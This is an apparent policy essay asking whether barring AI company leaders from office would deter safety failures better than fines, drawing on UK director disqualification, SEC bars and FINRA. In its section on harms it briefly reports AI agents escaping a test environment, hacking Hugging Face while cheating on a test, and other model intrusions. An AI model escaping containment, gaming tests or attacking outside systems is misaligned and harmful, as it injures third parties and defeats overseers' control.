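# Barring Company Leaders from Office as a Sanction for AI Safety Failures

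## What a bar is, and why it is proposed for AI companies

When a company breaks a safety rule, a government can punish the company, the people who run it, or both. Suppose a developer of advanced AI releases a model before finishing the safety tests it promised to run. A regulator could fine the company, which would pay while its chief executive stayed in post. In California, legislators cut the maximum penalty in the state's AI safety bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. An authority could instead bar the chief executive from office, who would then have to leave and could not take a similar post for years.

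The second sanction is a bar, which forbids a named person to hold certain posts or do certain work. It can be an order or a binding promise that the person gives in place of one. British and American authorities use bars against company directors, executives and stockbrokers. No head of a leading AI company is known to have been barred over safety, so any view of how the threat would work there has to rely on evidence from other industries.

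### Bars and the sanctions they resemble

In the UK, a bar usually takes the form of disqualification, which forbids a person from being a director of a company, or taking part in managing one, without a court's permission. This applies to companies in any line of business, so someone disqualified over a failed bakery cannot then run a software firm.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, has a narrower tool, the officer and director bar. It keeps a person from serving as an officer or director of a company that must file reports with the SEC, which mostly means a company whose shares or bonds the public can buy. It usually does not cover start-ups that have not gone public.

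Stockbroking has its own regime under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes such an organisation as a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. The SEC supervises FINRA and, as the Cato Institute notes, retains authority over consequential decisions. FINRA can bar an individual from working with its member firms, and it can expel a firm from membership.

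Expelling a firm does not end the careers of the people who worked there. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an analysis by the consultancy SLCG, which looked for brokerages that deserved FINRA's "restricted" label, a warning to investors. SLCG treated ties to brokers from expelled firms as one sign of trouble. It found at least 13 candidates, but FINRA did not give the label to any firm in the first year it had the power to do so.

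A bar differs from dismissal by a board because it binds every company within its scope, including those that want to hire the person. A board cannot stop a rival from hiring someone it has dismissed, and it can reverse its own decision. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days of what Fortune (2025) called a "temporary" ouster.

A personal fine leaves a leader in their job, and the employer can sometimes repay it (lawyers call this indemnification). Nobody can serve a bar on someone else's behalf. Imprisonment removes most of the practical means of running a company, but it requires a criminal conviction. Some campaigners and politicians have proposed prison terms for AI offences. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK Parliament by the campaign group ControlAI, would allow sentences of up to life for developing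 AI that can overpower or evade the state's forces. It contains no disqualification from office. In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office sets out up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

A bar most closely resembles the loss of a professional licence. A doctor who is struck off loses a permission that everyone needs in order to practise. Most company directors never needed permission, so a bar takes away a freedom they shared with everybody else. Finance is partly an exception. The Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes a scheme, in place since 2016, that identifies the senior decision-makers in financial firms and makes each of them clear about their responsibilities. Because this is done before anything goes wrong,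 it is easier to say afterwards whose failure it was.

### What a bar is for

Deterrence prevents misconduct through fear of the sanction, either in the person punished (specific deterrence) or in others who hear of the case (general deterrence). Incapacitation works without fear, because a person removed from the post can no longer misuse its powers. Courts and regulators often invoke a broader purpose, protection of the public, which includes both deterrence and incapacitation. It also covers cases where there is little to deter, such as an honest director who is incompetent at managing other people's money.

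People who argue about bars tend to move between these aims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Suppose a regulator bars a hundred brokers and none of them cheats a client in the next five years. That is good evidence of incapacitation, since they had no clients to cheat, but it is not evidence of general deterrence. Testing for deterrence would mean asking whether the brokers who kept their jobs behaved better than they would have if the hundred had not been barred. Even if the remaining brokers behaved exactly as before, the bars might still have protected many clients. A large number of orders is evidence only that the authority is active, because some of the people it bars may have been leaving the business anyway.

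Different aims also require different designs for a bar. To deter, the threat must be known in advance and matter to leaders when they make decisions. To incapacitate, the bar must fall on the person whose judgement was the problem, and it achieves little if a successor facing the same rivals and investors makes the same choices. A protective bar should last as long as the danger does, while a punitive one should last only as long as the wrong deserves. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, sees problems of proportionality in securities industry bars, but accepts that some may well be justified under the present deference to self-regulatory bodies.

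The comparison with corporate fines turns mostly on deterrence. A fine, unless it is big enough to close the company, incapacitates nobody.

### Frontier AI companies and their promises

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but a law needs a more precise definition. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) would cover any developer that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations on a model. Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^24 case by case, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would instead classify a model as frontier-class if its capabilities passed thresholds on a set of benchmarks that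 a new standards body would choose and keep updating. A changing definition is a drawback if the sanction is personal, because a rule can deter leaders only if they know it applies to them.

Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which describes which dangers the company tests for and how it will respond when it finds them. Ayobami traces the practice to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. A typical framework lists catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. It sets capability thresholds and a response for each, from extra safeguards to a halt in development.

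Much depends on the wording of the thresholds. Meta's framework, in the version that Ayobami examined, has three risk levels. A model is moderate risk if it would not significantly help someone carry out a threat scenario, high risk if it would help significantly but not make any catastrophic scenario possible, and critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" at least one catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta's own employees decide what counts as significant. Ayobami objects more generally that companies both write and enforce these frameworks. Google DeepMind's own safety council reviews how the company carries out its framework. Anthropic, in version 2.1 of its policy, kept the option of lowering its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without adequate ones.

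A safety commitment is any public promise a company makes about safety, in its framework or elsewhere, whether or not a law makes it binding. OpenAI's list of building blocks for a possible federal framework starts with voluntary pledges to the White House and goes on to the European Union's Code of Practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The landmark international pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024 and updated them on 7 February 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). ControlAI says the UK secured promises from companies to restrict development where the risks were unacceptable. It complains that the commitments remain voluntary, although a minister said Labour would work to make them mandatory.

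State officials can now enforce some of AI companies' safety promises. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it made formal commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations, as Fortune reported. California's SB 53 goes further and covers the industry. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. Companies therefore still write much of the standard by which the state will judge them.

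### Why a bar comes up at all

One argument for tougher sanctions is that competition discourages companies from investing in safety. Mark argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and risks losing the investors who pay for its next model. The post quotes Anthropic, which explained that it dropped a safety guarantee on new releases because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sanction has to outweigh that pressure, and a fine may not. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) also advises that US officers and directors are not normally personally liable for their companies'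 violations unless they take a direct part or completely neglect their duty to supervise.

Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded largely by industry, which would test frontier models before release, at first voluntarily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman called it "thoughtful". The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis's essay mentions "vetting key personnel" as a good practice for companies to adopt, but it names no sanction on individuals. The bar therefore extends the FINRA model in a way that Hassabis, its best-known advocate in AI, has not proposed. A body that copied only FINRA's role as an examiner would have no power to bar anyone from office.

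Every major frontier company except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Lawfare points out that membership is voluntary and that the Forum has no legal authority. A company expelled from the Forum could therefore carry on as before.

Bars would arguably add little to corporate criminal liability. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that convicting a company already affects the people behind it, including officers whose careers and reputations are at stake. If that is right, a well-designed corporate offence would achieve much of what a bar would, without anyone having to prove a case against a particular executive. But boards and investors would still decide the executive's future, and they may care more about the company's next model than about its past conviction.

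### Broken promises, false reports and harm

"Safety failure" covers several things, including broken promises and misreported compliance. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, and Ayobami treats this as a lapse from Google's commitment to report such information publicly. A company misreports its compliance when it claims tests it never ran or hides results it did not like. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify such claims easily.

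An AI company can cause harm. Slabe recounts that in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm while trying to cheat on the test. Independent investigators found that around 700 agents took part.

Any of these can happen without the others. A missing model card may hurt no one. The July attack did real damage, yet two lawyers whose analysis Slabe cites concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it technically has not broken the promise, which leaves a large gap in any sanction based on voluntary commitments.

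The three also differ in how directly they result from a leader's own choices. An authority can attribute a false statement to the chief executive who signed it. When a company releases a model ahead of its tests, its top leaders have often made that decision. Harm can also result from mistakes by much more junior staff. Anthropic attributed three intrusions by its own models to test environments that staff had failed to seal "due to a misunderstanding". The threat of a bar cannot directly prevent a misunderstanding, but it might lead a chief executive to spend more on the people and checks that would catch one.

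### The question in testable form

A chief executive has a finished model and a rival about to launch, but the company's framework requires three more weeks of testing. Would the threat of a bar do more than a corporate fine to change whether the executive releases the model early, given the same breach and the same chance of being caught?

A fair comparison of bars and fines has to hold the offence and the chance of punishment constant. If regulators reserve bars for the worst conduct, comparing barred executives with fined companies confuses the effect of the sanction with that of the offence. If a new power to bar arrives together with more inspectors, the inspectors may be responsible for any improvement. The two sanctions will seldom be equally likely, because a bar usually requires proof of what one person did or failed to do, while a fine requires proof only against the company. So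 even if a bar deters more than an equally likely fine, it could deter less in practice.

Whether a chief executive would fear a bar more than a fine depends just as much on the size of the fine. A bar of several years seems a heavier threat than a $1 million fine to almost any chief executive. The comparison is much less clear when the fine can reach a tenth of worldwide turnover, as ControlAI's bill would allow.

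## Director disqualification in the United Kingdom: the rules and the record

The Insolvency Service, a UK government agency, disqualified 1,158 company directors in the year to March 2026. About nine in ten had run companies that failed, and most cases involved abuse of Covid emergency support. The chief executive of a frontier AI company is in a very different position, but parts of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, the law behind these cases, also apply to people who run solvent companies.

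### Grounds for disqualification

Under section 2, a court can disqualify a person convicted of an indictable offence (one serious enough for trial by jury) connected with promoting, forming or managing a company. Courts have used this power after workplace-safety convictions. The maximum disqualification is 15 years. The Insolvency Service's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms Consultation* (2026) notes that the maximum is five years for minor offences, and that foreign convictions can also count.

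Section 2 lets the court choose whether to disqualify a director, but section 6 requires it to do so if the company has become insolvent or been dissolved and the director's conduct makes them "unfit to be concerned in the management of a company". Courts have interpreted unfitness broadly for decades. It does not require dishonesty, and the government applies the term to reckless and incompetent directors too. A court can also consider how the person ran other companies.

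Section 8 covers companies that are still solvent. The Secretary of State, acting through the Insolvency Service, can ask a court to disqualify a director whose conduct shows unfitness. Until 2015 the application had to be based on information from certain official investigations, such as inquiries into a live company's affairs. The government can now use any information, and other regulators send it cases. The consultation's examples are the Home Office (illegal workers), the tax authority (the minimum wage) and the Information Commissioner (unlawful communications). An AI regulator could presumably send cases too.

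Before starting a section 8 case, investigators have no specific power to demand information from directors of solvent companies. If another regulator's file shows that a company broke a rule but not who was responsible, the case may go no further. The government has proposed extending investigators' existing powers over failed companies to solvent ones.

Section 9A requires a court to disqualify a director whose company has broken competition law, if the director's conduct shows unfitness. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) brings these cases. According to *Bitter medicine for Cinven*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the CMA can prove the director's part by showing that the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or did not know about it but should have. The last of these would make it hard for a chief executive to rely on ignorance.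 Since April 2025 the CMA has also been able to seek disqualification for breaches of consumer law.

Other sections cover fraudulent trading, persistent failure to file documents and the promotion of tax avoidance schemes. No section makes breaking a safety rule in itself a ground for disqualification, so a case over a safety failure would have to rely on a conviction or a finding of unfitness.

The Act also covers shadow directors, who hold no formal post but whose instructions the directors usually follow, so a controlling owner cannot escape it by staying off the board. In a section 6 case, the court can consider a director's conduct at an overseas company together with their conduct at the company whose failure started the case. Bristows describes a competition disqualification as barring a person from acting as a director of any UK company, so it may have much less effect on someone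 who works abroad for a foreign company.

### From report to order

A typical case starts when a company becomes insolvent. The insolvency practitioner who takes over must report to the Insolvency Service on how the directors behaved. Officials use the report and anything else they know to decide whether to investigate.

The Insolvency Service cannot investigate everything. According to the consultation, the share of company insolvencies with signs of misconduct by directors rose from 10% in 2019 to 17% in 2023. If that share held in 2024, when 23,872 companies became insolvent, about 4,000 of them would have shown such signs. The enforcement tables for 2025/26 (Insolvency Service, 2026) list 2,235 companies selected for civil investigation. The years do not match exactly, but a large share of suspicious failures seem never to be investigated. Insolvency practitioners complain that the agency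 often does nothing with their reports.

If investigators find enough evidence, the Service sends each director a notice with the allegations and the length of disqualification it wants. The director can then offer an undertaking, a binding promise with the same effect as a court order. Directors have reason to do so because the Service often accepts a shorter period in return and does not normally claim its costs if they make the offer before court proceedings begin. In 2024/25, 81% of all disqualifications came from undertakings at this early stage, on average 22 months after the insolvency.

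If the director refuses or does not reply, the case goes to court. The government must file all its evidence at the start, and in complex cases the sworn statements can run to several hundred pages, with thousands of pages of documents attached. The director can file evidence in reply. The court then decides whether the director is unfit and, if so, how long the disqualification should last. Directors who lose usually have to pay the government's costs. The government has three years from the insolvency to start proceedings, unless the court allows longer. In 2024/25, court orders came on average 37 months after the insolvency.

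The risk of paying costs probably persuades many directors to settle. But people who run large companies typically have insurance that covers these costs, as the consultation acknowledges, so the directors with the most complicated cases are among those with the least reason to settle.

The government can also ask a court to close a solvent company that is harming the public. It obtained 52 such closures in 2025/26. Closing the company does not stop its directors from starting another one, and disqualifying them takes about two more years on average. In March 2026 the government proposed a near-automatic five-year disqualification for directors of companies closed in this way. It also proposed that officials, rather than courts, make disqualification decisions, with a right of appeal to a tribunal.

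### How long it lasts, and permission to act

A disqualification under section 6 lasts between two and 15 years. Courts set the length using three brackets from a 1991 case, *Re Sevenoaks Stationers*. The lowest, two to five years, is for cases that are not particularly serious. The middle bracket is five to ten years. The highest, over ten years, is for the worst cases, such as when a director has already served one disqualification.

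The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives some examples of disqualification. Two directors of a wedding entertainment company received eight-year bans because the company took £43,590 from 43 customers after the directors had decided to put it into liquidation. Another director received the maximum 15-year ban for forging bank statements to obtain £150,000 from a government loan scheme and making false tax claims, including an attempt to reclaim £4.3 million.

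Disqualified directors can sometimes stay at their company, because section 17 lets them ask a court for permission to go on managing a particular business. Bristows says that courts weigh the company's needs against the seriousness of the misconduct and give permission only in exceptional circumstances. A company that depended heavily on one person could easily argue that it needed them.

Nicholas Brown, former managing director of the demolition group Brown and Mason, asked the High Court for permission to remain a director after giving the CMA a seven-year disqualification undertaking over bid-rigging. He had interim permission to stay while the court considered his application, on conditions that barred him from being a director of any company except two named in the *Brown v CMA* judgment. The court then refused his application, according to both Macfarlanes' *High Court denies director's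 bid to stay in office after cartel disqualification* and Scottish Construction Now's *Disqualified demolition director loses High Court bid to stay in role*. Bristows reports that he won, perhaps because it mistook the interim permission for the final decision. Courts had granted permission in earlier CMA cases, and the judgment describes Brown's conditions as consistent with the ones set there.

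### Breaking a disqualification

Acting as a director while disqualified is a crime under section 13, punishable by up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. The person also becomes personally liable for debts the company incurs while they are in breach. If the company borrows heavily, this liability could be a bigger threat than the fine.

It is much less clear how often people break their disqualifications. The Insolvency Service's enforcement tables count 77 people convicted after its criminal investigations in 2025/26, but they separate only the Covid cases from the rest, so they do not show how many people were convicted of acting while disqualified. The Service states in its annual report that it has had no reports of breaches by "designated persons", but these are people disqualified under sanctions law, a separate scheme that began in April 2025. The statement therefore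 does not indicate how often ordinary disqualified directors commit breaches.

Breaches may also be hard to detect, because a disqualified person can have a friend or an employee registered as director and still give the instructions. The government sees growing evidence that people are becoming directors without understanding their duties, including some who act as fronts for organised crime.

The company register has not been much help in finding out who really runs a business. Before a 2023 law strengthened its powers, Companies House, which keeps the register, estimated that 5% to 20% of registered companies were fraudulent. One investigation, Operation Hammerhead, found about 41,000 entities with suspected links to organised crime, about 10,000 of which gave the same flat as their address.

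A disqualified chief executive of a well-known AI company could hardly keep doing the job in secret. They might still influence the company informally, for example as an adviser or a large shareholder, and a regulator would then have to prove that they were taking part in management.

### The record

The table compares the number of disqualifications in each of the last four financial years with the range the Insolvency Service had planned for. The share over ten years and all the counts except 2025/26 come from the Insolvency Service's annual report. The 2025/26 count and the Covid figures come from *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* (2026) by Mather, a solicitor, which uses a later revision that raised the 2025/26 total from 1,153 to 1,158. The planned ranges and staff numbers come from *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Request* (2026), the Insolvency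 Service's reply to a member of the public.

| Year | Disqualifications | Planned range | Covid-support cases | Share over ten years | Budgeted full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 942 | 900–1,000 | – | 19.7% | 395 |
| 2023/24 | 1,222 | 1,012–1,030 | 831 | 25.3% | 343 |
| 2024/25 | 1,037 | 1,000–1,100 | 737 | 20.6% | 480 |
| 2025/26 | 1,158 | 1,050–1,165 | 773 | 20.3% | 559 |

The mean disqualification in 2025/26 lasted 8.1 years. Covid cases averaged 9.4 years, and all others averaged about five and a half years, near the bottom of the middle bracket.

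Section 6 accounted for 1,044 of the disqualifications in 2025/26. Of these, 773 involved Covid support and 119 involved treating the tax authority unfairly compared with other creditors. On Mather's figures, Covid cases made up 69% of all disqualifications over the three years to March 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Covid support abuse behind more than half of 3,280 director bans*, puts the share at 55%.

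That leaves about 110 disqualifications under sections 2 and 8 together. The official tables do not separate them, but the agency had planned for 75 under section 8 and 30 under section 2. In the same year it disqualified 107 directors whose companies had employed illegal workers. Such companies are usually solvent, which makes section 8 the normal route. So although section 8 is the most obvious way to disqualify the head of a solvent AI company, the government probably uses it mainly for illegal working cases.

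These figures cover only the Insolvency Service's own cases under sections 2, 6 and 8. They leave out, for example, competition cases and directors disqualified for failing to file company documents. *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says* (Young, 2026) reports that 23 directors received disqualifications totalling 70 years in the first quarter of 2026, or about three years each.

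There are no reliable figures on which industries disqualified directors come from. In a second freedom-of-information reply, from May 2026, the Insolvency Service said it records a company's industry only if a court ordered the liquidation. Most of its disqualification work concerns other companies, mainly ones that went into voluntary liquidation. Any ranking of industries therefore covers only a minority of cases, and there is no good count of disqualified directors from technology companies.

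A rise in disqualifications could mean that directors are behaving worse or that investigators are working harder, while a fall could mean that the threat of disqualification is deterring misconduct or that the agency is short of money. The number was within the planned range in three of the four years, which suggests that it depends at least partly on the agency's plans.

The number of disqualifications also depends on which cases the agency chooses. Its planners expected a fully trained investigator to complete 18 to 24 fast-track cases a year about Bounce Back Loans, a Covid scheme for small businesses, but only seven to nine ordinary cases. This may help explain why the agency disqualified the most people in 2023/24, the year with the fewest budgeted staff. An agency that wanted a high count would do better to pursue many small borrowers than one large company, even if the large company's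 case would deter more directors.

The government says there is limited evidence that the system deters misconduct, because too few directors know about it. This view draws on its own research with directors and others. The government estimates that disqualifications brought an economic benefit of £90 million in 2023/24 and £36 million in 2024/25, excluding any further benefit from deterrence, which it has not valued. Lack of awareness would be a smaller problem at a frontier AI company, whose lawyers could explain the risk, so a weak effect on small-business owners would not prove that the threat fails to deter better-informed directors.

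### Small companies and large ones

The official tables do not record company size, but the sums involved are usually modest. In 2025/26 the Insolvency Service obtained 125 orders and undertakings requiring directors to pay compensation, averaging about £36,000 each. Its estimate of the economic benefit in 2024/25 comes to about £35,000 per disqualification.

The Insolvency Service's research has found a consistent belief that prominent people from large companies escape disqualification while directors of small and medium-sized ones do not. This belief doesn't prove that the disparity exists, but the procedure makes it plausible. Most cases begin with a report on a failed company, and no such report is made on a large company that stays solvent. It is also harder to show which director was responsible in a large company. Investigations into complex companies often take more than three years,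 which is the usual deadline for starting a case, and the government has proposed extending the deadline to five years.

Large companies appear more often in competition cases. The CMA began actively using its disqualification power in December 2016 and had disqualified 16 people by June 2020. Bristows put the total at 29 in late 2025 and said the CMA had gone to court in only nine cases. The CMA has become more ambitious about whom it pursues, but its pace has slowed, with the first 16 disqualifications taking three and a half years and the next 13 taking more than five.

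Disqualification periods in competition cases vary widely. By March 2021 the longest were 12 and 11 years, for two former directors of FP McCann, a company in a cartel for concrete drainage products, according to Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm. Competition Policy International reports much shorter periods for three directors in the Fourfront Group, an office fit-out business. Clive Lucking, its founder and chief executive, was disqualified for four years and nine months after contributing to ten breaches on contracts worth more than £11.9 million. A colleague was disqualified for 18 months, less than the two-year minimum for an unfit director of a failed company.

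These cases show that the head of a working business can be disqualified, but most have involved smaller companies. Bristows attributes this to the standard of proof. The CMA has usually succeeded against directors who knew about the illegal conduct at first hand and had often started it. At a bigger company, the chief executive may be several layers of management away from the decision. Disqualification also tends to come on top of a fine, which makes the effects of the two sanctions hard to separate. In the demolition case involving Brown, the CMA fined ten firms a total of nearly £60 million and disqualified four directors.

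The CMA tried to disqualify the head of a listed company, but its case lost its legal basis on appeal. In 2022 it found that several drug companies had made an illegal agreement over prochlorperazine, an anti-nausea medicine, and fined them £35.3 million. It then sought to disqualify seven directors, including Peter Butterfield, chief executive of Alliance Pharma, as *UK CMA launches High Court disqualification order against Alliance Pharma CEO* reported. The Competition Appeal Tribunal heard the disqualification cases together with the companies' appeals. It upheld the appeals and quashed the CMA's decision, according to the barristers' chambers Brick Court. The disqualifications could not go ahead without a breach of competition law. The CMA asked for more time to seek permission to appeal, as the Tribunal's *Reasoned Order (Extension Application)* (2024) records.

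Another drug case has gone better for the CMA. Between 2009 and 2017, Advanz Pharma raised the price of liothyronine, a thyroid drug, from £20 to £247 a box. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that this was illegal and left in place fines of £99 million on Advanz and two former owners, the investment firms Cinven and HgCapital. According to press reports that Bristows cites, the CMA was considering action against two of Cinven's top executives, which would be its first against the managers of a private equity fund. The CMA has also told John Beighton, who led the Advanz companies for more than half of the period, that it intends to ask the High Court to disqualify him. In Chemist+Druggist's *CMA seeks to disqualify ex-pharma CEO over thyroid drug prices*, Beighton said he had "every confidence" in his defence. Any disqualification would come at least eight years after the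 overcharging ended.

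## SEC bars and FINRA expulsions in the United States: the rules and the record

The United States has no federal equivalent of UK disqualification, which bars a person from managing any company. American bars apply to particular fields of regulation, and two of the best known come from securities law. The SEC obtains few bars by British standards. In fiscal year 2025 it obtained orders barring 119 people from serving as officers and directors of public companies, as many people as the UK's Insolvency Service disqualifies in a little over five weeks. A FINRA bar applies only to the brokerage business, but it excludes a person from every part of that business.

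### What the SEC has to prove

To bar someone from office, the SEC must first prove securities fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers deception in buying or selling securities, or section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers schemes to defraud buyers. Both require an intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. The SEC must then show that the person is unfit to serve, whereas in the UK incompetence alone can make a director unfit.

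Running a company dangerously is therefore not grounds for an SEC bar unless someone also misled investors about the danger. In 2025 the SEC brought a case against Allarity Therapeutics, a drug company, for concealing the Food and Drug Administration's harsh criticism of its main cancer drug. The company paid $2.5 million to settle, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). If Allarity had published the criticism and continued with the same drug, the SEC would have had no fraud to pursue.

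Since 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies have had to certify their companies' financial statements, which makes it easier to connect a false report to a person. *The Themes of Sarbanes-Oxley as Reflected in the Commission's Enforcement Program* (Cutler, 2004), a speech by the SEC's enforcement director, describes the case of the president of Vaso Active Pharmaceuticals, who certified reports containing false and misleading statements. The settlement included a five-year bar. Cutler said that executives could no longer excuse themselves as "the big picture person". An AI law that required chief executives to certify their companies' safety reports would presumably weaken the same excuse.

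### Which companies and posts it covers

Most companies that must report to the SEC are publicly traded, but the rule also covers private companies with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or at least 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors. Employees who received their shares as pay generally do not count towards these limits, so a start-up can grow very large and remain outside the rule.

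The fraud laws also cover private companies. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private start-up, for raising more than $42 million with false statements about its use of AI. Nate had told investors that AI processed its transactions, but Cooley reports that, according to the SEC, contract workers entered most of the orders by hand. A bar in such a case would keep the founder from serving as an officer or director of a reporting company, but not from founding another private AI company. The SEC's bar on Elizabeth Holmes had the same gap, since her blood-testing company, Theranos, was also private.

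SEC rules define an officer partly by function, so a person who routinely does the work of a president or finance chief counts as an officer regardless of title. A barred person can still own shares or take a less senior job at the same company. They could also advise it, as long as the advice did not amount to doing an officer's job.

### From "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness"

The SEC negotiated lifetime bars in settlements long before Congress expressly authorized them. Barnard's 2005 history and critique of the bar, *Rule 10b-5 and the "Unfitness" Question*, found only one published court opinion from before 1990 that included a lifetime bar. In 1990 Congress let federal courts impose a bar, permanent or temporary and with or without conditions, on a person whose conduct showed "substantial unfitness", but it did not define the phrase.

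A New York court had to do so in *SEC v. Shah* (1993). Shah, a senior executive at a drug company, had bribed government drug examiners and then traded in the company's shares, knowing that the price would drop if the bribery came out. The judge considered six factors:

1. how serious the fraud was;
2. whether the person had offended before;
3. what position they held at the time;
4. how deliberately they acted;
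5. how much they stood to gain;
6. how likely they were to do it again.

The judge refused to impose a lifetime bar on Shah. Shah had traded openly, in his own name, and the judge thought he was unlikely to reoffend. He had also pleaded guilty to the bribery and already faced a permanent ban from working for pharmaceutical companies. Barnard counts the case as one of only two reported decisions in which a district court refused the SEC any bar, so most judges who reached the question seem to have ordered one.

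*SEC v. Patel* (1995), which arose from the same company, is still the leading case. The federal appeals court in New York called the six factors useful, but said judges could consider others and need not apply all six. It put most weight on the last. Before imposing a lifetime bar on a defendant with no earlier record, the judge must set out facts showing that the misconduct is likely to recur. The judge must also consider whether a milder sanction would be enough, such as a bar limited to one industry or to five years.

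The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, changed the standard for a bar from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". Berg's *Unfit to Serve* explains that the Act also let the SEC impose the bar itself in an administrative proceeding, without going to federal court. The SEC still had to show both fraud and unfitness.

The courts' approach changed less than might be expected when the standard went from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". In *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013), the federal appeals court in New York held that judges could keep using the *Patel* factors under the new standard, and upheld a ten-year bar on a pharmaceutical executive for insider trading. The SEC now has to show less unfitness, but its arguments still address the same factors.

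A judge who follows *Patel* focuses on whether the defendant is likely to repeat the misconduct and gives little weight to whether a bar would deter other executives. The test therefore serves incapacitation more than deterrence. A chief executive with a clean record could argue that a single fraud, even one with enormous consequences, was out of character, and under *Patel* a judge would have good reason to take that argument seriously.

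Barnard also asks why an executive who organises a securities fraud should be any more unfit to run a company than one who organises a breach of environmental or health and safety law. Congress apparently saw a difference, but Barnard does not find it obvious. For AI, this means that American law already treats some conduct as proof that a person should not lead a public company, but does not include endangering the public in that category.

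### What *Jarkesy* changed

The Supreme Court has since made the administrative route less useful. After an SEC administrative judge found that hedge fund manager George Jarkesy had committed fraud, the SEC ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty and barred him from several kinds of securities work. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC's own proceedings have no juries, so it has to bring those cases in federal court.

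In *Jarkesy*, the Court reasoned that a monetary penalty designed to punish and deter is the kind of remedy that courts of law have historically imposed with juries. It did not decide whether the same applies to bars. In principle the SEC can still ask one of its own judges for a bar alone, but it would have to give up the penalty or seek it separately in court. When a defendant contests a fraud case, the SEC therefore has good reason to seek both sanctions in federal court, where a jury can decide whether there was fraud and the judge decides on the bar. The ruling makes little difference to settlements, because a defendant who settles gives up the right to a trial.

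A court may yet extend *Jarkesy* to bars. Barnard cites several older rulings that bars on bankers, brokers and commodities traders were remedies, not punishments. But the Supreme Court treated an intention to deter as a sign that the SEC's penalties were punitive, so presenting bars as a deterrent could be legally risky. The SEC's annual statement for 2025, reproduced on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes action against individuals in general as a deterrent, but describes non-monetary remedies as a way to protect investors from the same people in future.

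### How often the SEC uses the bar

The SEC's requests for bars rose quickly at the start of the century. Law Journal Newsletters' *SOX Lowers the Bar for Barring Directors and Officers* (2004) reported that the SEC asked federal courts for 38 bars in 2000, in 7.5% of the cases it started that year. It asked for 51 in 2001, 126 in 2002 and 170 in 2003, when the share reached 25%. Sarbanes-Oxley became law only in July 2002, so the new standard cannot explain all of that year's increase. The scandals that led to the law had probably also made the SEC ask for bars more often.

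Recent figures count the bars the SEC obtained, so they are not directly comparable with those requests. In the table, standalone actions are new cases. Follow-on proceedings seek to bar or suspend people from securities work, such as broking or investment advice, after a conviction or court order. They are separate from officer and director bars. Until 2025 the totals also included actions against companies for late filings. The action counts up to 2025 come from Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), and those for 2026 from the SEC (2026).

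| Fiscal year | All actions | Standalone actions | Follow-on proceedings | Officer and director bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 784 | 501 | 162 | 133 |
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | 93 | 124 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | 69 | 119 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | 113 | – |

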